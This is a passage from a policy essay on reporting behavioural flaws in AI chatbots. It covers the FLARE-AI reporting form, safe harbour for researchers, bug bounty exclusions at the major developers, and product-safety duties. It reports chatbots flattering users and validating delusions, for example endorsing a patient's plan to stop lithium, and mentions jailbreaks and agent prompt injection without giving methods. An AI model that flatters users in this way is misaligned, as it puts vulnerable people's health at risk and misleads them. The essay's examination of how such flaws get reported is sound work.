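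- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The first two answers determine which of four kinds of report the person fills in. The lithium tester, who has harmed nobody and found nothing an attacker could use, would file a hazard report. If a real patient had stopped taking the medicine, the patient's family would file an incident report. A "yes" to the third question ends the ordinary process, and the site directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing such material can be a crime.

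The form has up to 30 fields, of which only six are compulsory. The people who would receive the reports wanted more detail, including the exact model version and how the person accessed it, but security researchers warned that a long form would discourage people from reporting. During the design, academic researchers pointed out that sycophancy may look minor in a single conversation but be severe across a whole population of users. The form now asks separately about severity to individuals and to society, which matters particularly for behavioral flaws.

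At the end, the site produces a standardized file that other organizations' software can read. It suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers, and the reporter decides who gets the file. Recipients may include several developers, security agencies and public databases of AI incidents. Many companies' chatbots are sycophantic, so a report about one gives the other companies something to look for. But the report is hardly credible notice to them until someone has tried the same conversations on their models.

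The lead developers of FLARE-AI came from MIT, Northeastern, Harvard and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Between June and August 2025, they consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and others came from CERT/CC, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, bug bounty companies and universities. The organizations include Thorn, a child-safety group, but no mental health or patients' group. This gap is notable because Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, gives a chatbot that triggers delusional thinking as an example of what people could report.

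Organizations that helped design the form have not necessarily agreed to receive reports. Longpre and colleagues worked with a group that includes CERT/CC, MITRE, the OECD, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they write that several of these collaborators have committed to connect their systems. But at the launch, Zhu and colleagues said the site delivered reports only to "a few organizations", which they did not name. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* identifies one connection, to the platform on which CERT/CC receives vulnerability reports. CERT/CC staff review reports from FLARE-AI and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers. This process suits a hijacked agent better than the lithium case, which has no attacker and would fit badly in a catalog of exploitable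 weaknesses.

### Safe harbor and the clearinghouse proposal

A reporting form is little help to people who fear punishment for how they found the flaw. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, considers safe harbor for such people central to what AI developers should learn from software security.

Existing safe harbors may not cover research on model behavior. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) explains the problem for jailbreaks. Developers' usage policies prohibit attempts to elicit harmful output, so anyone testing for it breaks the rules. The safe harbor often belongs to a security program that explicitly excludes jailbreaks, which leaves testers unsure whether it applies to them.

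The lithium tester is in a similar position, though they are not trying to defeat any safeguard. An automated system could flag hundreds of conversations with an invented patient as abuse, and the developer might close the account. A safe harbor would help only if it explicitly covered behavioral research and permitted simulated users, though it could still forbid access to other people's conversations. Even a well-drafted safe harbor is only the developer's promise, so it does not bind prosecutors or other companies.

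Evaluators have some leverage to secure safe harbor from developers. Transluce reserves the right to publish without first notifying a developer that offers no safe harbor or has retaliated against researchers. This gives developers that want to hear about a flaw before the public does a reason to offer protection. Even for developers that offer it, Transluce decides case by case whether to give advance notice of sycophancy or manipulation.

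Barton-Cooper and Gleave also describe what happens when researchers do report flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of harmful requests, and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers and has contacts at others. Even so, Gleave finds that companies dispute the severity of reports and don't guarantee that they will act on them.

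They want developers to accept reports all year and publish the criteria by which they grade them. An independent expert should be able to hear appeals, and a developer should need a senior executive's approval to overrule the expert and should include each such decision in published statistics. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade reports for the whole industry, notify every affected developer at once and publish how long each took to fix its problems. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) similarly proposes a center that would pass reports to everyone able to act on them.

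Most of this would work for ordinary behavior, but the plan for the clearinghouse to verify the identity of everyone who submits a report and impose limited confidentiality terms would need to change. Those precautions make sense for someone who knows how to extract weapon instructions, but they would protect nobody if applied to a mother with a saved copy of her son's conversations, and they would discourage her from reporting.

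### Whether the premises hold

These proposals assume that outsiders find flaws that developers miss, that outsiders report those flaws only if doing so is safe and useful, and that developers act sooner when someone else keeps track of the reports. If all three assumptions are true, developers should protect people who report behavioral flaws and accept an outside record of their reports.

The history of GPT-4o only partly supports the claim about outsiders. OpenAI's own specialists noticed before release that the HH version was too eager to please, so OpenAI did not need outsiders to detect that flaw. But outsiders could tell it about the consequences. A developer can use AI reviewers to search millions of conversations for people who say they will stop taking lithium, but the conversations seldom show who did stop and what happened next, which a relative or doctor may know. Outsiders can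 also test for effects on groups that the developer has neglected. Longpre and colleagues cite an independent audit of LinkedIn's search for job candidates, which examined possible bias by gender and race and produced findings that complemented the company's own evaluations. That audit is better evidence for this purpose than successful jailbreaks because it concerned ordinary behavior, without an attacker.

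The evidence that people who report flaws need safety and a useful response comes mostly from researchers describing their own frustrations. Longpre told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that people either email flaws to developers, "never to be seen again", or denounce the company on social media. Lauren McIlvenny, a director at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, thinks many flaws have gone unreported, though nobody can count them.

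Ordinary users behaved differently in the spring of 2025, when large numbers of them complained about GPT-4o without a safe harbor or any prospect of a reply. They had broken no rules, so they had little to fear. The premise is therefore strongest for professional testers. For users and their families, a dependable reply probably matters more than legal protection, and they will tend to go public if they can't get a reply.

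OpenAI withdrew HH within a weekend of public ridicule, but the ridicule was brief, unlike a permanent record, and covered only flaws that were easy to mock. Cattell and colleagues cite research by Raji and Buolamwini on the effect of publicly naming companies whose AI products gave biased results to support the view that external pressure may improve AI systems. Evidence from software also suggests that disclosure and deadlines speed up repairs.

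Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare two Anthropic programs for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic accepts jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons only through a restricted program with a nondisclosure agreement. For jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks on its Fable 5 model, it lets anyone submit a report and publish once both sides agree on timing. Anthropic set up the open program after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure explains the difference. Pressure probably explains some of it, but publishing a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons may also be more dangerous than publishing one that helps with cyberattacks, which would justify tighter rules regardless of pressure.

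In September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for announcing misbehavior by its models and described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Says This Is When and How It Will Announce New Model Misbehavior*). The framework is an improvement, but it leaves OpenAI to decide what to announce. A bill that Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced in June 2026 would instead have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, maintain a central database of AI flaws, as Knight reports.

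If readers treated a public count of reports as a measure of danger, the developer with the best reporting channel would have the longest list and the worst reputation. It would be fairer to compare developers by how long they take to respond, or by the share of their rejections that a panel reverses.

### Could a developer define the flaw away?

If a developer's model card makes few commitments, people who report flaws have little to hold the developer to. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of Mistral, a French company that released a model with a sparse card as raw material for other people's products. Because of that stated purpose, many flaws that would be reportable in Meta's more fully documented Llama 2 are not reportable in Mistral's model. This creates a perverse incentive to publish less, because a developer that publishes detailed rules exposes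 itself to more valid complaints.

Their answer is a "common use" clause. Once a certain share of users or number of products rely on a model for some purpose, that purpose comes within the model's scope even if the developer never mentioned it. If a report concerns a use the card does not cover, the panel decides whether the use is common, assesses the harm and consults the developer about technical constraints. It can then recommend treating the behavior as a flaw, suggest interim measures, or decide that the public should know about the behavior even though it is out of scope. Because so many people ask chatbots about their health, a developer could not dismiss the lithium report by declaring that its model was not for medical use.

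This works well for omitted uses, but less well when rules conflict. Suppose the developer also instructs its model to be encouraging and to respect users' choices about their own lives. It can then claim that praising a user for stopping lithium is intended behavior. Cattell and colleagues foresee that an output may violate one stated intent and satisfy another, and they leave such conflicts to the panel. The panel would need medical and ethical judgment as well as statistics. It would also have to apply the rules in force at the time of the conversation, because otherwise the developer could win by amending them afterward.

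The clause also needs someone to set the threshold for common use. Cattell and colleagues would have individual companies set it first, and perhaps later an industry coalition or an independent body. Until then, the companies would choose the threshold even though they have the most to gain from a high one. FLARE-AI accepts implicit policies, which helps people file reports regardless, but the developer can still answer that it broke no promise. The objection is therefore strong against a voluntary scheme, but weaker against developers that already publish detailed rules, as OpenAI does. HH violated OpenAI's written guidance on sycophancy, and nobody outside the company had a procedure for holding it to that guidance.

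### Would weak reports drown the good ones?

Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that FLARE-AI could be useful, but warned of a flood of reports, many of them not serious. Software companies already have this problem. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes machine-written reports that overload security teams and disrupt bug bounty programs. Model behavior could attract far more reports, since anyone can have an opinion about a chatbot's manner. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in early 2025 had filed a report, OpenAI would have received 5,000 a week. FLARE-AI could add to the load by making it easy to send each report to many recipients.

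Automation can remove some of the work of reviewing reports. Cattell and colleagues propose that software rerun the submitted samples before anyone reads the report, which would filter out fabricated reports and flaws the developer has already fixed. For intermittent behavior, the software would have to run each sample repeatedly, and another model would probably have to judge the answers. Security researchers who tried FLARE-AI expected many reports that differed only slightly in wording, and suggested grouping reports by meaning.

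Duplicate reports are a nuisance in software, but they can be informative when the flaw is behavioral. The emails that OpenAI's executives received in March 2025 meant little individually but together amounted to credible notice, so a triage team that dismissed each one as anecdotal would have discarded the evidence. Even grouped reports cannot establish how common a flaw is, because nobody knows how many people saw it and did not report it. They can also come from a campaign. More than 20,000 people signed petitions about the retirement of GPT-4o, and a similar group could report a safer model as cold and defective. Cattell and colleagues worry about submissions that serve the sender's agenda, which is one reason they insist on samples that others can check.

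A shared clearinghouse could sort each report once on behalf of all recipients, although someone would have to pay for enough staff. Rewards would increase the number of weak reports, and both FLARE-AI and the procedure that Cattell and colleagues propose work without them. But Stanford CRFM urges developers to widen their bounties to cover safety and trustworthiness, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have the companies jointly fund rewards for jailbreaks. A developer could open a protected channel for behavioral flaws, answer the reports it receives and submit to an outside panel without paying reporters.

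## The case for keeping model behavior out of bug bounties

Most large AI developers run bug bounties, but these don't pay for reports of sycophancy or other ordinary model behavior. Google and OpenAI have explained their reasons most fully. Both ask people to report harmful answers, but they argue that bounties suit flaws an engineer can confirm and repair one at a time. They think reports about behavior should go to the people who train the models.

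### What the main programs cover

OpenAI kept model behavior out of its first bug bounty, which opened in April 2023 with a top reward of $20,000 (Fortune, 2023). TechTarget reported that the rules put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless it had a further security impact that OpenAI could verify. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compares seven developers and lists only Anthropic as paying for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of questions. It lists no bounty for model flaws at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

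OpenAI has since added two programs. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary biology bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. It chooses participants from applicants, who must sign a nondisclosure agreement.

Google launched a dedicated AI bug bounty program in October 2025, replacing part of an older program that covered abuse of its products. The highest basic reward is $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). Multipliers can raise it to $30,000 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*).

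The public programs of Anthropic, Meta and xAI and Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* also tie payment to security or privacy. Anthropic pays for jailbreaks separately, up to $35,000 according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Program | Pays for | Does not pay for | Top reward | Where other reports go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
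| OpenAI Security (2023 rules) | Security vulnerabilities and exposed access keys | Prompts and responses without a security impact | $20,000 at launch | A separate form |
| OpenAI Safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, evasion of account controls, some other flaws case by case | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses without demonstrable impact | $7,500 | The Security bounty for security matters; occasional private campaigns for jailbreaks |
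| OpenAI biology (private) | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | Anything else | $50,000 | OpenAI's Safety and Security bounties |
| Google AI | Harmful actions by an AI product, data leaks, model theft and similar attacks | Jailbreaks, alignment issues, and prompt injection as such | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | Feedback tools inside each product |
| Anthropic public | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | $35,000, in the separate jailbreak program | A dedicated email address |
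| Microsoft Copilot | Vulnerabilities with a security impact | Content-related issues | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | The same portal, under "AI derived harm" |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws, including extraction of a model's training data | Other model behavior | $300,000 | Other feedback channels |
| xAI | Flaws with a security impact | Findings with negligible security impact | $20,000 | The AI safety team's email address |

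The top rewards are a poor guide to how much each company cares about its models. Meta offers $300,000 for taking control of its mobile apps remotely or breaking into a protected WhatsApp system, a category that does not cover what a chatbot tells its users. Microsoft does not pay for reports of inaccurate answers from the business version of Copilot.

None of the eight programs lists sycophancy or user manipulation as eligible for a reward. OpenAI's Safety bounty comes closest because it covers some harm that involves no attacker. If an agent takes a harmful action on its own, a researcher can claim a reward by showing that the harm is plausible and material. According to the Forum post, the program also covers agents that use tools in ways that mislead the user. OpenAI will pay for a report that its model deleted someone's files without permission, but it has not committed to paying if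 the model persuaded the person to delete them.

### Whether a validation spiral could earn a reward

OpenAI says it may also reward flaws outside its listed paid categories "on a case-by-case basis". Researchers must identify "direct paths to user harm" and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A report of a validation spiral is more likely to qualify under this clause than under any other in the eight programs.

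Harm to a user is the easiest part to show. The clause does not mention an attacker, and a man who quits his job because a chatbot convinced him that his colleagues were spying on him is a user who has been harmed.

A direct path to harm is harder to show. Weeks of conversation, the user's own decisions and perhaps an existing illness come between the model's agreement and the injury, so OpenAI could reasonably call the path indirect. The tester who posed as a patient planning to quit lithium has a better case, because a single reply encourages a dangerous act.

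A report about sycophancy could meet the demand for a discrete remedy, even though retraining a model to agree less is a large and uncertain project. OpenAI has already used several discrete measures against sycophancy. It changed GPT-4o's system prompt overnight, withdrew the HH version in about a day, and later rerouted sensitive conversations to safer models. The lithium tester could recommend such rerouting whenever a user announces a plan to stop a prescribed medicine. Engineers could build that and check that it worked. The model would still have a general tendency to agree, but the clause requires remediation steps, which need not be a complete cure.

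Other parts of the rules make a reward less likely. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that OpenAI reserves the $7,500 maximum for severe, consistently reproducible problems with clear recommended mitigations, and decides every award at its discretion. The announcement's 50% reproducibility threshold applies to hijacked agents, so it does not automatically exclude a model that fails in 7% of conversations, though a reviewer might not call that consistent. OpenAI also refuses to pay for disallowed content because such problems are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes", as quoted in *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. A reviewer who considered flattery a content problem could reject the report for that reason alone.

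The lithium tester, with 200 recorded conversations and a proposed remedy, therefore has an arguable claim. A mother with one saved copy of her son's conversations has almost no claim, because she can't measure how often the model behaves that way and is unlikely to propose an engineering change. According to the Forum post, the program has rewarded only six reports since it started in July 2025, before the public launch. The average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. OpenAI doesn't say which reports it accepted or rejected, so outsiders can't tell how it applies the clause.

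### How common the exclusions are

The companies in the table are among the largest developers. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) covers a much wider group of 264 companies, taken from lists of AI products compiled by the market research firm Gartner. The researchers searched security contact files, bug bounty platforms and the web for each company's disclosure policy. They found policies for 168 companies and no reporting channel for the other 96 (36%). Only 48 companies mentioned AI-related risks in their policies, which is 18% of all 264 or 29% of those with a policy. The study followed changes up to August 2025, so it predates both Google's dedicated AI program and the public launch of OpenAI's Safety bounty.

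For each type of flaw, Piao and colleagues then counted how many of the policies that addressed it would accept a report. Each percentage below is a share of the few policies that addressed that type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Policies that address it | Policies that accept it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by attacking it) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
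| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but one in seven is 14%. With so few policies, one more company accepting reports of hallucinations would double the figure. The largest group in the study, 115 companies, had reporting channels but had not updated their own policies to deal with AI, which is not the same as excluding it. At least one of them, the coding-tool company Cursor, had fixed a vulnerability in which a prompt injection made its agent run an attacker's code.

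The count does not include sycophancy. The closest categories are hallucination and harmful output, which Priceline's policy defines as "harmful, inappropriate, or misleading responses", so the figures are only indirect evidence about sycophancy. The general pattern is clear enough, though. Companies readily accept flaws that expose data or their own models, but are much less willing to accept flaws where the damage comes from what the model says.

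Piao and colleagues also recorded companies' reasons for excluding flaws. The most common was that the reporter could not show enough impact (eight instances), followed by the claims that the behavior was expected (seven) and that nobody could reproduce it reliably (five). Companies said only twice that they could not patch the flaw, although OpenAI has relied heavily on that argument. Several of the more common reasons fit sycophancy poorly. Its impact may appear only later in the user's life, and the behavior isn't acceptable just because a developer expects it sometimes.

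To check whether the policies matched the harm that people reported, the researchers used a public database to examine about 320 incidents involving the companies that mentioned AI. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26%, AI failures and limitations 25%, and misinformation 15%. Few policies invited reports about content, so the incidents that became public were often of kinds that bounties excluded. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is biased, because the database depends on news coverage and public submissions, while companies may fix security flaws without anyone outside hearing of them. The comparison shows demand for a way to report harmful content, though not necessarily a paid one.

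### The companies' reasons

According to OpenAI's 2023 rules, as quoted by TechTarget, safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and require "substantial research and a broader approach". This fairly describes sycophancy in early 2025. Bounties work well when they pay for new information that leads to a definite task, but OpenAI already knew that models tended to flatter users, and another example from a researcher would have given its engineers nothing they could fix that week.

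Google's argument is mainly about timing. It wants its bounty to reward researchers promptly, and SecurityWeek quotes it as doubting that a reward program is "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Reports about content help its safety teams diagnose a model's behavior and carry out what Google calls "long-term, model-wide safety training" (quoted in *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*). People planning such training need to see trends across many reports, and one report is seldom conclusive. If Google paid only after the training had worked, a researcher might wait many months, but if it paid at once, it would often pay for an odd answer that reflected no wider tendency. OpenAI accepted or rejected reports in two hours on average when it launched its first bounty, according to Fortune, whereas its later work on how GPT-5 responds to people in distress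 took months.

The way bounties handle duplicate reports also suits software much better than behavior. Anthropic rewards only the first report of a vulnerability, and pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* ruled out payment for problems the company already knew about. Under terms like these, only the first person to document sycophancy would be paid, although repeated reports of a behavioral flaw are useful evidence. A developer could pay for every report instead, but that would attract even more weak and machine-written ones.

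Including model behavior in bug bounties can also harm security. The people who assess bounty reports are mostly security engineers. They can tell whether a malicious calendar entry lets an attacker open someone's smart shutters, as researchers demonstrated against a Google product, but they have no particular skill in judging whether a chatbot answered a manic user well. If they also had to settle arguments about a model's tone, a report of leaked medical records might wait longer for attention. Piao and colleagues observe that companies already find it hard to encourage reports about AI without attracting many that are irrelevant to security.

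Some of the companies' reasoning fits jailbreaks better than flattery. Google's earlier rules excluded misleading or false content that a person generated "in your own session". This makes sense when a researcher has worked hard to extract a forbidden answer that no one else sees. But in a validation spiral, the harm occurs in the user's own session, and the user did not set out to be misled. Piao and colleagues compare AI models with spell-checkers, which improve the spelling of abusive and false text without anyone treating that as a bug. The comparison fits a model that tidies up a user's mistaken essay on request better than one that praises the mistake unprompted, against its developer's published rules.

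### Bounties without discrete bugs

Developers sometimes pay for reports of problems that have no discrete fix. A jailbreak isn't caused by a faulty line of code, and Google has said that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Yet OpenAI offers $50,000 for one in biology, and it made the problem manageable by defining success narrowly. In the GPT-5.5 version of the program, a jailbreak had to get past all five questions in a fixed biosafety challenge, so the researcher and the company could agree on whether it had worked.

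A developer could run a similar contest for sycophancy. It might publish descriptions of several fictional users with dangerous plans, then offer a prize for an ordinary conversation in which the model endorses a plan in more than a stated share of repeated runs. The developer could avoid most of the trouble with duplicates by paying once for each distinct kind of failure and closing the contest on a set date. Independent clinicians could judge the answers. The contest would give outsiders a reason to look for failures that the developer's own tests had missed, though it would not show how often real users have such conversations.

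Bounties for algorithmic bias, a system's tendency to treat some groups worse than others, are a small precedent. Like sycophancy, bias usually shows up as a pattern across many outputs and needs no attacker. Skyscanner, a travel search company, gives bounty hunters a sample query for "AI Bias Testing", and some companies introduced rewards for problems such as bias in 2024, as Piao and colleagues found. By then, Anthropic had run an invitation-only program that paid for reports of safety problems in its released models. HackerOne, a company that hosts bounties, tells customers in its *AI Bug Bounty* that these programs can cover safety as well as security.

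These examples show that a bounty can cover more than security. They are weaker evidence that paying for behavioral reports improves models, since a company can run such a program without fixing much. The companies' reasons justify keeping sycophancy reports out of a permanent bounty that pays the first finder of each bug, but they don't rule out an occasional contest with a narrow question and a clear test.

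### Why feedback buttons miss flattery

If behavioral reports don't belong in bounties, they need another channel that works. Google uses the feedback tool inside each product, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes the company asking people to keep reporting jailbreaks and alignment issues there. Anyone can use these tools without knowing what a vulnerability is. SecurityWeek also says that such reports should include the model, the context and other metadata, all of which a relative's email might omit.

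Reporting channels are weak at catching flattery because people who enjoy being agreed with are unlikely to report it. The senders of the March 2025 emails probably would not have looked for a way to complain about ChatGPT. Even a user with doubts may see no single answer worth reporting, because each reply in a validation spiral can look like ordinary encouragement. Others, such as a parent or psychiatrist, are in a better position to notice the problem, but they usually have no access to the user's account.

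Google could reply that rating an answer is different from reporting one. A thumbs-up records whether the user was pleased, which OpenAI mistakenly treated as a sign of quality with GPT-4o. Staff can investigate a reported problem without counting how many other people liked the answer. Relying on reports does keep the developer from training on approval, but people who see nothing wrong won't file them.

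Another reply is that a large service needs only a few dissatisfied users to expose a flaw. User complaints did help get HH withdrawn, but HH's flattery was unusually blatant, and OpenAI kept the milder GG in service despite similar complaints. The people who find a model's manner annoying may also differ from those whose beliefs it is reinforcing, so their complaints are weak evidence of the more serious harm.

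Developers can also look for flattery themselves by testing each new version and having AI reviewers search real conversations. These methods can catch flattery even when users like it, so they suit this flaw better than any feedback button. But they aren't a form of user feedback, and developers who use them still need outsiders to report what happens after a conversation ends.

Finally, a bounty would not prompt flattered users to report the problem either. Someone who believes that ChatGPT has revealed a cosmic secret won't write up the conversation for $250. Payment might attract skilled testers, who can recognize flattery because they are looking for it, but relatives and doctors mainly need an address to write to and someone to read what they send. The trouble with feedback buttons is therefore a good reason to let people other than the user report problems, but only a modest reason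 to pay them.

### Reports that earn no payment

A company can decline to pay for a report and still accept it. Microsoft lets people submit content problems through the same portal as security vulnerabilities by selecting "AI derived harm", so they don't have to work out which department is responsible. Anthropic excludes model behavior from its public bounty but asks people to email examples with enough detail for its staff to replicate them. In the study by Piao and colleagues, eight companies kept AI problems out of their formal programs but offered another way to report them.

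The 96 companies without any channel give a person who notices that one of their products encourages delusions nowhere obvious to send the evidence. Seven more had channels but explicitly refused reports about AI vulnerabilities, at least for a time. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies with no channel at least publish an email address for bug reports, but they don't insist that bounties cover safety problems. They see a use for separate addresses, which let a company track abuse and hallucinations without promising a technical fix, provided it also has a procedure for intervening when the harm becomes intolerable.

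A dedicated reporting address does not guarantee that a report gets attention. xAI has an email address for model safety issues, but Barton-Cooper's report to its safety team received only an automated reply. Under its earlier abuse program, Google warned that its staff could answer only reports of abuse-related vulnerabilities, and it directed people reporting false or misleading answers to other tools. A user who presses a feedback button may therefore never learn whether anyone read the report.

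Leaving model behavior out of a bounty can also remove non-financial protections for researchers. Among the 48 policies that mentioned AI, 65% committed the company to a timetable for responding and 67% included some form of safe harbor. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a submission within three business days, to try to keep the researcher informed, and not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its policy. But those promises apply to "vulnerabilities", so they may not cover someone who emails evidence of sycophancy.

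A developer could settle that doubt by extending the same promises to behavioral reports while continuing to pay only for security flaws. This would take staff time, and a lot of it if thousands of people write in, but the developer can automate acknowledgments as long as a person later reviews reports of serious harm. Few of the security researchers in the Commerce Department survey expected payment, and relatives of people in a validation spiral have even less reason to care about a bounty.

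## The case for treating behavioral flaws as product-safety defects

Unlike coordinated disclosure and bug bounties, product-safety duties don't depend on terms that a company offers to the person who reports a flaw. If a parent tells a manufacturer that its cot can collapse, the manufacturer has to consider every other family that owns one, and in the United States it may have to inform a federal agency within days. These duties apply whether or not the parent tested the cot responsibly or agreed to keep quiet. On the third view of behavioral flaws, a developer that learns its model encourages delusions is in the same position as the cot maker, and has to protect its users and give a regulator the facts.

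This view does a lot for users but less for the person who reported the flaw. When a parent reports a problem with a cot, the maker can meet all its legal duties without telling the parent what it found.

### The letter of December 2025

The fullest official statement of this view is a letter that the attorneys general of 42 states and territories (2025) sent on December 9, 2025 to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Apple. Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the group, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). California and Texas did not sign.

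In the letter, the attorneys general link "sycophantic and delusional outputs" to several deaths, to poisonings and to hospitalizations for psychosis. They argue that existing state laws require companies to warn users of risks and to avoid marketing defective products, and that companies must keep looking for and correcting harmful outputs after release. To explain how thumbs-up ratings can make a model sycophantic, they cite the account of the HH update that OpenAI gave its customers, which thus also serves as evidence that developers know about the problem.

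Five of the letter's 16 demands bear most directly on what a company does after notice:

- **Recall.** A company that cannot stem dangerous outputs should recall the product, using procedures with a proven record. A footnote refers to the recall checklist of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household goods.
- **Timelines.** Companies should publish how quickly they detect and respond to these outputs, for example within 24 hours for high-risk ones, and keep a public log of incidents and corrections.
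- **Notice to users.** Companies should promptly and directly tell people who were exposed to potentially harmful outputs.
- **Responsible executives.** Companies should name the executives who answer for these problems and include safety in the measures of their performance.
- **Outside testers.** Academics and civil society groups should be able to test systems before release and publish their findings without the company's approval.

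The attorneys general also want companies to accept anonymous complaints and to publish statistics on complaints about sycophancy. A company that had to count these complaints would find it harder to treat each one as an isolated case.

The letter's weakest point is its definition of a delusional output, which covers anything false or likely to mislead, including output that makes the chatbot seem human. Models make factual errors constantly. The demand for direct notice applies only to "potentially harmful" outputs, but the letter sets no threshold for how likely or serious the harm must be. Without one, a company could send so many notices that users stopped reading them.

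Joint letters like this have no legal force, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* points out, but they do document that the recipients were warned. Many of the incidents in the letter involve ChatGPT, Meta's chatbots or Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, so the warning was much more specific for those companies than for some other recipients. Apple received a general caution about the industry, which is hardly credible notice of a flaw in an Apple product.

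### What followed the letter

The attorneys general asked for commitments by January 16, 2026. Friedman (2025) reported in *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* that OpenAI was reviewing the letter and said it shared the concerns, Microsoft declined to comment, and Google and Character Technologies had not yet replied.

Any private promises OpenAI made did not satisfy the states. The June 2026 subpoena asked for documents on sycophancy, user engagement and retention, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Goddard (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*. Investigators can therefore look for evidence that OpenAI tolerated flattery because it kept users coming back. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively", according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026).

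Florida had already sued OpenAI. Its Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of deceptive trade practices and of creating a public nuisance. It also seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production. On October 14, eight more states filed separate suits under their consumer-protection laws (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). Five of them (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia) had signed the December letter. The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users and wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

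No court had ruled on these allegations when the states made them, but suits of this type can lead a company to change its product. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. Such suits usually come long after the first injuries, whereas product-safety law is meant to get the information to a regulator in time to prevent more.

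### How product-safety law turns notice into a duty

Two US laws address safety defects in physical products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) enforces the Consumer Product Safety Act, which covers most household goods. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which covers vehicles and their equipment.

| | Consumer products | Vehicles |
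|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty to report | Information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | The manufacturer's determination that a vehicle has a safety-related defect |
| Time to investigate | Normally 10 working days | No fixed period |
| Time to tell the agency | 24 hours once the information is reportable | Five working days after the determination |
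| Notice to owners | Part of a recall that the company agrees to or the CPSC orders | Within 60 days of the report to NHTSA |
| Usual remedy | Repair, replacement or refund | Repair, replacement or refund |
| Maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations, before adjustment for inflation | $15 million | $105 million |

The threshold for reporting a problem with a consumer product is deliberately low. The CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions* explains that a company may have to report even if nobody has been hurt, and that a report does not automatically lead to a recall. Under the *Code of Federal Regulations* (2019), a company can deny in its report that the product is defective. After 10 working days, the CPSC presumes that the company knows what a diligent investigation would have found, so a company gains nothing by not investigating.

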